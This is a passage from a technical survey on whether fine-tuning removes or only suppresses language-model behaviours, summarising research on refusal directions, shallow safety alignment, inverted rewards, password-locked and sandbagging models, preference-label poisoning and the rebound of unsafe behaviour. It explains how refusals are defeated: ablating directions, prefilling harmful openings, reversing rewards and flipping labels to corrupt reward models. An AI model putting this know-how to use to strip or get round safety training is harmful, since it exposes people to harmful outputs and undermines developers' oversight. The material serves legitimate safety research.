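With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B still resisted over 95% of harmful requests in one benchmark when it ran with its default safety instructions. Arditi and colleagues also say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and that the finding may not hold for proprietary or future models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by a similar method, and confirmed on both multiple-choice and open-ended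 questions that the directions affected refusals as expected.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found more than one direction that controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, it found cones, which are regions of directions, with up to five dimensions. Any direction inside such a cone can increase or decrease how often the model refuses.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crimes and declining requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind,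 including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

Weakening the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to them as if they were human. A single direction therefore describes safety refusals fairly well but is a poor summary of refusal in general.

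Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks stopped a model from refusing without changing its internal representation of the request as harmful, so the information that the safeguard needed was still in the network.

### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where in an answer safety training makes a difference, rather than which neurons and directions it changes. They took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of a safety-trained model and its pre-trained version at each token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

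The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such openings on pre-trained models that had received no safety training. Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer already began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the figure dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pre-training how a refusal continues, so safety training needed to do little more than make the opening likely.

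Conversely, when the first tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. This fits the earlier point that penalising the opening of a long output can leave the rest almost unchanged. Retraining on harmful answers also changes a model most at the opening tokens.

Qi and colleagues explain why training produces this pattern. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's answers open with a refusal, it almost never generates the middle of a harmful answer, so nothing penalises those later tokens.

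But even when the change in what a model writes is shallow, its hidden states can still show signs of harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at later and later points in an answer, and examined the hidden states there. These states separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further into the answer the marker was placed. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens, which may be why it does so little to stop a harmful answer once it has begun.

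### Safety training that reaches further

Different training can extend suppression further into an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. Its predictions then differed from the pre-trained model's further into harmful answers, and it often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from a staged form of DPO. Its measure of suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. Attacks that supplied a harmful opening also worked less well against the resulting models.

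Training can also spread safety across more neurons. Earlier work had found that a few thousand neurons account for much of a model's refusal behaviour. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched those neurons off in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families while training the models to keep refusing, so that other parts of the network had to take over. Disabling three times as many neurons as had been enough to defeat the original models then had little effect on the retrained ones. Removing a single refusal direction also weakened refusal much less.

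Both methods improve the safeguard, but neither is designed to remove the harmful knowledge behind it. Even if refusal were spread across the whole network, the model could still contain all of that knowledge. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude attacks by further fine-tuning from their study.

### From surviving parts to returning behaviour

Much of the argument that fine-tuning suppresses penalised behaviours depends on inferring that a behaviour can return because its parts are still in the network. The evidence for this inference varies in strength.

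Nearly unchanged weights are weak evidence that a suppressed ability remains in the network. DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity while barely changing its weights. If changes that small can suppress a behaviour, other small changes might destroy an ability, so the size of the change does not show whether the ability was suppressed or destroyed.

A successful probe is only weak evidence that a suppressed ability remains. Jain and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Probes could still detect twists from the models' hidden states. But a model may need to recognise a twist in order to avoid one, so the probe could succeed even if the model had forgotten how to write them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu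 and colleagues (2026) likewise urge caution about what can be concluded from the mere presence of information in a network.

Interventions are more convincing because the behaviour itself comes back. The return of GPT-2's toxicity to 0.458, close to its original score, shows that the toxic neurons still worked, but it does not show that the edit undid what DPO had done. Making these neurons easier to activate might raise toxicity in any model that has them, including one that nobody had penalised. Editing a network by hand can also put it into states that no ordinary prompt or training run would produce.

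Retraining tests the inference most directly, if there is a comparison model that never had the ability. The story experiment included one, pre-trained on stories without twists. According to an automatic classifier, 12% of its stories had a twist before retraining. Jain and colleagues tried six ways of training twists out of the other models, and only two lowered the rate to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the models trained in those two ways reached 44% and 56%, and the comparison model reached 31%. After 300 steps, they were at 81% and 69%, and the comparison model was at 44%. Their advantage had disappeared by 3,000 steps. The ability had clearly survived, but the advantage was moderate, and the models were tiny.

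Brief retraining does not always restore a behaviour in full. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO and compares it with DPO. REPO trains a small second network to distinguish toxic from harmless text using the hidden state at each token, and trains the language model to make toxic and harmless hidden states indistinguishable. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original. In GPT-2 small, REPO changed the deeper layers strongly and almost only at toxic words, whereas DPO made weaker changes across many layers and tokens.

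Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then retrained the detoxified models briefly on toxic examples. The toxicity score of the DPO version of GPT-2 medium rose from 0.224 to 0.357, a little under half of the way back to the original 0.513. The DPO version of Gemma-2B rose from 0.244 to 0.304, only a quarter of the way back to its original 0.486. The REPO versions regained less toxicity, reaching 0.294 for GPT-2 medium and 0.257 for Gemma-2B.

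The method of attack mattered as much as the training. Specially optimised prompts raised the toxicity score of the DPO version of GPT-2 medium to 0.660, well above the original model's score, but raised that of the DPO version of Gemma-2B only to 0.269. The same penalty therefore left toxicity easy to recover with these prompts in GPT-2 medium but fairly hard to recover in Gemma-2B. REPO resisted attacks better in nearly every comparison. However, without a model that had never learned toxic language for comparison, the scores can't show whether REPO removed the ability or only suppressed it more firmly.

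## What has happened when a reward was actually inverted?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally inverted a reward while fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy style. Human raters compared the continuations, with instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The reward model trained on their choices would therefore have given such text very low scores.

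A code change flipped the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after the run had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord that would let any rater stop a training run that was going wrong.

### Why the text stayed fluent

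Ziegler and colleagues were struck that the output was not gibberish. They explain that a reward with the wrong sign normally makes a model incoherent, but this bug had also reversed the KL penalty, so the model kept producing natural language while it was optimised for negative sentiment. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same explanation almost word for word.

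This is hard to reconcile with the objective, R = r − β log(π/ρ). If the bug flipped each sign once, the model trained on −r + β log(π/ρ). The second term then rewards text that is unlikely under the reference model, and gibberish is the easiest text of that kind to produce. In the published sentiment runs, the software also raised β whenever the model had drifted past a target, so a flipped penalty would have rewarded drift more strongly as the model drifted further. Even leaving the penalty out of a normal run ruined the text. One sample included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

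The explanation does work if "the reward" means the whole of R, and the bug flipped the KL term a second time.

| What the bug flipped | Resulting objective | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| r alone | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, with low scores from raters |
| All of R | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| All of R, then the KL term again | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, with low scores from raters |

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script about the accident, suggests how a single mistake could have inverted the reward but left the KL penalty intact. Someone may have deleted a minus sign from a variable that the code used in both the KL term and the total. According to the script, OpenAI never revealed the exact details, so this explanation remains a guess, but the fluent output fits only with an intact KL penalty.

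A model can still change a lot under an intact KL penalty. If training restricts it to one kind of text and changes nothing else, its KL divergence from the reference model is −log q, where q is the probability that the reference model produces that kind of text. The published sentiment runs had a target divergence of 10, so a model could stay within that limit while writing only a kind of text that the reference model produced about once in 22,000 attempts (q = e⁻¹⁰).

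The flipped reward pulled GPT-2 towards the mirror-image optimum described earlier, which doesn't depend on any previous penalty. Nobody had first trained the model to avoid explicit text, so the accident was not a case of reactivation. It does show that a reward which identifies bad outputs can also steer a model towards them. The reward model learned to recognise explicit text because of the rule about it, and the bug then made such text the target. Without that rule, the flipped reward would presumably have produced gloomy stories instead.

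### Waiting for an insult

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so a flipped reward can strengthen only what the model samples. GPT-2 must therefore have written some explicit text, or something close to it, early in the run. But a model already penalised for an output may almost never write it.

If an output has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The penalised customer-service model from the earlier example insults about 0.1% of customers, so it takes 1,000 replies on average to see one insult, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Those are small numbers for reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues used two million continuations in a run. At the model's starting rate, a run of that size would produce about 2,000 insults. If a stronger penalty had cut the starting rate to one in a million, it would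 produce about two.

Rarity also shrinks the average update. Suppose that the flipped reward is 1 for an insult and 0 for anything else, and treat the logits as free to move independently. A training step of size η then raises the logit of insult y by the following amounts:

Written example of y: Δz_y = η (1 − π_y)

Flipped reward, on average: Δz_y = η π_y (1 − π_y)

The reward's update has an extra factor of π_y, the probability of the insult, because the model has to produce the insult before the reward can act on it. When that probability is 0.1%, the reinforcement learning update is a thousand times smaller than the update from a written example, and at one in a million it is a million times smaller. Progress speeds up as insults become more common, so most of the training time passes while they are still rare.

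GRPO, the standard method mentioned earlier, scores each answer against others to the same prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, points out that a group contributes no gradient when all its answers earn the same reward. If 0.1% of replies were insults and each group had eight replies, more than 99% of groups would contain no insult and the model would learn nothing from them. If one reply in a million were an insult, only one group in 125,000 would contain one.

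A graded reward can lead a model to outputs it would never have sampled at the start. If the reward scores curt replies above polite ones, the model can become curt, then rude, and eventually insulting. The reward model in the 2019 accident gave graded scores, which may partly explain why explicit text took over so quickly.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far ordinary reinforcement learning takes a model beyond the answers it already samples. It tested models on the same questions before and after training, allowing up to thousands of attempts at each. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions that the originals could solve, and at most 2% of the questions they solved were ones the originals had failed to solve. On one hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised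 the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

The limit is practical, and some models get past it. One solved 48 questions that the original model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways. Supervised training on written solutions kept or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

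### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether demonstrations and rewards could recover abilities that they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. The model's good answers with the password showed that it still had the ability. The recovery attempts did not use the password, and covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and criticism of faulty code.

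A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, often even when each area had its own password. However, examples from an area the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

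Rewards were less reliable. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never gives a correct answer to reward. When the researchers trained the locked model to emit random tokens instead, rewards recovered none of the hidden ability. Graded rewards sped up training somewhat but did not change these results much.

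The researchers tried to recover the same locked abilities with each method, so the failures came from the method, not from a loss of ability. Failing to bring back a behaviour by flipping a reward is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour was removed, because it may still occur, but too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken a lock for reasons that have little to do with the content of the examples. As a check, they fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught nothing useful, yet performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Locks also differ in strength. In a toy task, small networks that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned it through fine-tuning.

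Reward-based recovery was probably easier in these experiments than it would be in real cases. The weak model had learned to imitate good answers, so even its failures were attempts at the task. The locks also came from imitation rather than from a penalty. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, which may have made the ability easier to bring back.

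Later work confirms that demonstrations are effective. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct answers as the most widely adopted way to recover abilities hidden by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports an equally good method that edits hidden states instead of weights. In eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this method closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest performance. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the edit passed a threshold, and then the ability returned.

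### Reversing the reward for refusals

Inverted rewards can also undo safety training. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), a paper on defences, a reward that favoured harmful answers made safety-trained models stop refusing within 50 training steps. Reversing the reward again doesn't necessarily make a model safe. *HarmRLVR* (2025) reports that a model trained to give harmful answers still gave them about 96% of the time after training with a reversed reward, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81% to 53%.

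The same safety reward almost eliminated harmful answers in a different model, where 29% of answers were harmful at the start. A shortage of refusals to reward may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because about 3% of the damaged model's answers were still not harmful, far more than the one in a thousand discussed above.

### When only some of the labels are flipped

In practice, a reward is more often wrong some of the time than wrong throughout. Suppose that an automatic checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

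J = 1 − a − b

Gupta and Joshi use this quantity to explain how random errors affect training. If a fraction f of all rewards flips at random, a and b both equal f, so J is 1 − 2f. Flipping 40% of rewards leaves a fifth of the signal, still in the correct direction. Flipping 50% leaves no signal, and flipping more than that inverts it. Experiments on code generation broadly follow this pattern, with slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

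Some models still learn when many of the rewards are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted, although J is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

A wrong answer key does less harm than a flipped reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still went well when 60% of the answers in the key were random wrong ones. At 90%, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct answer. This fits the formula, because a model seldom gives the same random wrong number as the key, so a is close to zero and the errors mostly leave right answers unrewarded. J is then about 0.4 at 60% and 0.1 at 90%, so the reward is weak but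 not inverted. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a harsher test, replacing correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. In most settings, results stayed close to those with a clean key as long as no more than 30% of the answers were wrong.

A model's behaviour does not always follow the reward, even when the reward is plainly wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses a finding by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math models improved at mathematics when rewards were random or favoured incorrect answers. It attributes the improvement to training that activated memorised answers. Good behaviour that survives an inverted reward is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can still produce the bad behaviour.

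Reward errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. The damage from such a trigger depended on how much extra reward it brought and how often the model produced it at the start of training. The second factor is another example of the sampling limit.

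### Flipped preferences in DPO

DPO doesn't sample, so flipped labels act on it directly. Suppose that a random fraction f of similar preference pairs have their labels swapped, and that the model can't memorise them one by one. The loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the better answer over the worse one by

((1 − f) / f)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, this factor is about 3.5 billion when 10% of the labels are wrong, 4,800 at 30% and 7 at 45%. It is exactly 1 at 50%, and at 70% it favours the worse answer by 4,800 to 1. Random errors therefore greatly weaken the preference before they reverse it.

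Someone who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than someone who flips the same number at random. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse this for log-linear models, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that flipping a label shifts the training gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. The number of flips needed to reach a chosen target grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data pull the model away from it.

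The fixed shift also suggests a defence, because a developer can calculate how much harm each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) discard the pairs with the largest potential effect or give them less weight. To test this, they flipped 30% of 160,000 labels and used the KL divergence over a fixed set of answers to measure how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean labels.

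When the flipped pairs were those with the largest effect, discarding them cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving them less weight cut it to 0.064. This is close to the best case for the defence, since it removes the pairs the attacker chose. Against flips aimed at a particular target, discarding and down-weighting improved on a comparable model by only 9% and 5%. The developer also has to set an upper limit on the number of flips in advance, and when there are few flips, losing good data can do more harm than the attack. The guarantees cover log-linear models, and small networks of other kinds have had only preliminary tests.

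### Reward models that came to prefer harm

Inverted labels can also corrupt the reward model itself. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two leading reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice. All the pairs came from one field, either medicine or finance, and the labels marked plausible but harmful advice as better than sound advice. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport, home safety and relationships.

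Before this training, both reward models scored the sound answer higher every time. Afterwards, they usually scored the harmful answer higher, including in fields the training had not covered. This is emergent misalignment in models that score other models' outputs.

Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, using either supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers or DPO on both answers. They counted a language model as preferring whichever answer it gave the higher average log probability per token.

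| Base model and training field | Language model before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama, medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The reward models were easier to train to prefer harmful text than the language models were, although reward scores and likelihoods are not strictly comparable. A model that prefers harmful text in a comparison also does not necessarily write it. On general questions, the language models trained with DPO gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning gave them 1.2% to 8% of the time.

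The reward models' internals may explain why so little data was enough. A reward model computes its score by comparing the hidden state at the last token with a fixed scoring direction. In the Llama version, the average hidden states for sound and harmful answers originally differed by about 15° in their angle to that direction. Training on harmful preferences shrank this gap almost to zero and then reversed it, to about 1° the other way. A control model, which learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, showed the same shrinkage but no reversal, and it preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs. The new preference was also much weaker. The original model scored sound advice 37 points higher on average, whereas the retrained models scored harmful advice about 3 points higher.

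The inversion affected only some kinds of harm. On pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama version preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, it lost 7 to 11 points but still usually chose the safe answer. Its overall score fell by about 5 points and stayed above the untouched Qwen version's, so a developer who relied on that score could easily miss the change.

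Puri and Prakash did not go on to train a language model with an inverted reward model. They cite work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), who used a language model as the grader and found that misalignment passed from the reward to the model, but only after a short round of supervised training. Before that, the model produced too few bad answers for the reward to reinforce.

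## How quickly does training in the opposite direction undo a penalty?

Most experiments on how quickly a penalty can be undone use supervised fine-tuning, because it supplies the penalised text directly, whereas a flipped reward can only strengthen outputs that the model produces on its own. A behaviour returns easily if undoing the penalty takes much less training than applying it did. This is different from the behaviour becoming easier to produce than it originally was, which would mean that the penalised model needs less training or prompting than the same model did before the penalty. Few experiments include the comparison with the unpenalised model needed to show this.

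### Springs and compression

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) study how easily a fine-tuned model can return to its earlier behaviour. They use "inverse alignment" to mean bringing the model's behaviour back close to where it began, using a much smaller dataset than the one it was fine-tuned on. They call a model "elastic" if a simple procedure and a small dataset are enough to do this.

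Their explanation starts from data compression. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a code can use short codewords for likely text and long ones for unlikely text. The ideal codeword for a text with probability P has −log₂ P bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore trains it to compress that dataset.

Ji and colleagues treat a model's whole history as the joint compression of a huge pre-training dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller dataset from later fine-tuning. A model of limited size cannot fit all this text perfectly, and it saves the most bits by favouring the largest dataset. (They compare this to a region that invests in its metropolis before its villages.) Their theorem describes what happens as the later fine-tuning data grow:

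change in fit to alignment data ≈ c × (N_pre / N_align) × change in fit to pre-training data

N_pre and N_align are the sizes of the two datasets, and c is a constant. If pre-training used a million times as much text as alignment, later fine-tuning would disturb the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a million times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly when pulled, with the soft spring stretching much further than the stiff one.

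The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are statistically independent and that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in each. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory. A more basic problem is that the theorem describes a model that compresses all the data at once, whereas a real model trains on the datasets in sequence, and the most recent training often has the most influence.

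The direction of the effect is also in doubt, because the paper interprets a rise in its measure of fit as worse compression. It defines the measure as a constant minus the code length, so a rise means better compression. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

### Training backwards and forwards

Ji and colleagues first tested whether training moves a model back towards an earlier checkpoint more easily than forwards to a later one. They fine-tuned pre-trained models on three equal parts of a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each part, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backwards).

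Training backwards between checkpoints gave a lower training loss than training forwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gaps were often small. Between the first two checkpoints of Llama2-7B on safety data, the loss was 0.2730 backwards and 0.2809 forwards, a difference of 3%. The difference ranged from 0.3% to 17% across the safety comparisons, and the largest on any dataset was 30%, for Llama3-8B on general instructions.

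This is weak evidence of a pull towards pre-training, because every checkpoint in the comparison had already gone through some fine-tuning. The backward loss could also be lower simply because a later checkpoint has trained on all the data that shaped an earlier checkpoint's answers, while the earlier one has trained on only some of the data that shaped the later one's.

Their test of rebound is more informative. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one task, the models learned to continue film reviews positively and then negatively. In the other, they learned to answer questions safely and then unsafely.

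Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but they lost this advantage after a small number of negative examples and ended up with worse scores than models with less positive training. Their higher starting scores could explain a steeper drop, but not why they finished below the other models. Scores levelled off after the steep drop. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the models being close to their pre-trained behaviour by then, which is hard to train them away from.

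Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the first drop was faster in the larger models. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama that had trained on more text, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens in one series and from 2 to 3 trillion in another. A model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded on film reviews. Models rebounded too when Ji and colleagues reversed their training using DPO with swapped labels, and when models learned to write negative reviews before learning to write positive ones.

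The TinyLlama results fit the theory well, because it holds that models pre-trained on more data have a stronger tendency to return to their pre-trained behaviour. But larger and better-trained models may just need fewer examples to learn anything, including bad behaviour. Separating these explanations would require giving the negative examples to models with no positive training and checking whether the larger ones also changed faster.

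### A formula for the speed of reversal

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the reversal step by step. They work out how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the "alignment score", S, which is the probability that the model gives an acceptable output, averaged over prompts.

In the simplest case there is one prompt, the output is a single token, and training can move each logit independently. This is the case of an "identity kernel". Let g(y) be the share of the model's acceptable outputs that are y, and let b(y) be the corresponding share of its unacceptable outputs. If the training text has distribution p, a step of size η changes the score by

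ΔS = η S (1 − S) (D + R)

D = Σ p(y) g(y) − Σ p(y) b(y)

R = (1 − S) Σ b(y)² − S Σ g(y)²

D, the "driving force", is positive when the training text resembles the model's acceptable outputs more than its unacceptable ones. R, the "rebound force", usually pushes against whichever kind of output is more common. The sums of squares measure how concentrated each kind is on a few outputs. For example, Σ g(y)² is 1 if the model has only one acceptable output and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones.

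The penalised customer-service model is polite 73.6% of the time, curt 26.3% and insulting 0.1%. If we treat each kind of reply as one output, Σ g(y)² is about 0.61. Training the model on insults gives D = −1 and R = −0.61, so the rebound force makes the push towards insults about 60% stronger. But S(1 − S) is about 0.001, compared with 0.0475 in the original model, so the insult rate at first grows almost fifty times more slowly than it would have without the penalty.

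The name "rebound force" can mislead, because R depends on the model's current distribution, not its earlier state. Supervised fine-tuning pushes each logit up in proportion to the target probability, which gives D, and down in proportion to the model's own probability, which gives R. If the model trained on samples of its own output, the two would cancel exactly on average. In the example, R would disappear at an insult rate of 38%, not at the original 5%, provided the ratio of polite to curt replies stayed the same.

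In a real network, training on one text also changes the probabilities of others. Huang and colleagues represent these effects with a matrix called a kernel, which weights each term in the formula by how strongly one text affects another. They assume the pattern of these effects stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. They could not measure the forces directly in large models, so their experiments test only whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

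### Forward, back and forward again

Huang and colleagues trained models in three stages: towards a behaviour, away from it, and towards it again. They used pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after brief training on general instructions. (They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its pre-trained version had already had some safety training.)

In the reverse stage, models that had learned to answer safely soon returned to their original safety rate, regardless of how long the forward stage had lasted.

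Bad behaviour was just as easy to reverse. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful or incorrect advice until they showed emergent misalignment, and a few steps of training on good advice then removed most of it. Training on film reviews produced the same pattern in both directions. In both cases, the models went back towards what they did before fine-tuning, so a quick return to bad behaviour does not show that models are especially prone to it.

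The researchers also tested the prediction that narrow training data make a behaviour easier to reverse. They taught models to refuse harmful requests using four sets of answers:

| Training answers | Variety |
|---|---|
| The same refusal sentence every time | Lowest |
| Ten similar refusal sentences | Low |
| Ordinary refusals written by another model | Higher |
| Those refusals rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic | Highest |

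Huang and colleagues found that models trained on narrower answers reached lower safety rates. These models also lost safety faster in the reverse stage, even when compared at the same safety rate. This happened whether the reverse stage used harmful answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

The simple formula accounts for a moderate effect. When a model that nearly always refuses is trained on a single harmful answer, the driving force is about −1 regardless of how varied its refusals are. The rebound force is about −0.1 if the model has ten equally likely refusals and −1 if it has only one, so the total push grows from about −1.1 to −2. However, the four sets of answers also differ in length and content, so variety may not be the only cause.

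Huang and colleagues started the third stage from checkpoints where the score had returned to within half a percentage point of its original value for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. The longer a model had trained on a behaviour in the first stage, the faster it relearned it in the third. They call this "rehearsal priming" and found it for safe answers, misaligned advice, and both positive and negative reviews.

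Two models can have the same score but distribute probability differently among their acceptable outputs. For example, both may answer safely half of the time while one still favours the phrases it learned in the first stage. When training returns to the first-stage data, that model has a larger driving force and improves faster. Huang and colleagues suggest that a similar process could explain benign relearning, in which harmless text on a related subject restores knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

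To look for such traces, they measured the probability Gemma-2-2B gave to the first-stage text after the reverse stage. In one safety run, the typical probability per token was 25% in the original model, 32% in a model whose first stage had lasted 128 steps and 35% in one whose first stage had lasted 1,024 steps, although all three models were about equally safe. For positive film reviews, the corresponding figures were 5.0%, 5.5% and 5.6%.

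Part of the rise may come from the reverse stage, which also taught the models about answers to similar questions, or about film reviews. The original model had not gone through that stage. The further rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence that the first stage left a trace. This further rise appeared in all three runs for safety and sentiment, but the misalignment results were noisier.

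### Does longer training make a behaviour come back faster?

Ji and colleagues found that the models with the most positive training fell fastest and furthest when trained in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues found a rapid return to the baseline regardless of how long they had trained the model in the first stage. Both groups used film reviews and questions from the same safety dataset, so subject matter alone does not explain the difference in their results.

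The formula suggests one way to reconcile the two results. The rebound force depends on the score and on how narrow the model's outputs are, not directly on the length of training. Longer training could strengthen the rebound while it is still raising the score or narrowing the outputs, then have little further effect. The experiments also differed, since Ji and colleagues varied the number of different examples and Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps. Neither paper tests this explanation, so it is still unsettled whether deeper training makes a behaviour return faster.

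The papers also differ on where a reversed model ends up. According to Ji and colleagues, it returns to its pre-trained distribution. Huang and colleagues found that a model can match its original score while its probabilities still carry traces of earlier training. Rehearsal priming is also difficult to explain by elasticity alone. A pull towards pre-training should slow the third stage, which moves the model away from its original behaviour, and it doesn't explain why a longer first stage speeds up the third. But Huang and colleagues consider their findings compatible with such a pull acting alongside the traces of earlier training.

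There is some independent evidence of such a pull. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on different subsets of a harmless instruction dataset. Models trained on the examples with the largest gradients, which demand the biggest changes to the weights, ended up closer to their pre-trained versions than models trained on examples with moderate gradients. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the KL divergence from the pre-trained version was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with moderate ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.51 and 0.68.

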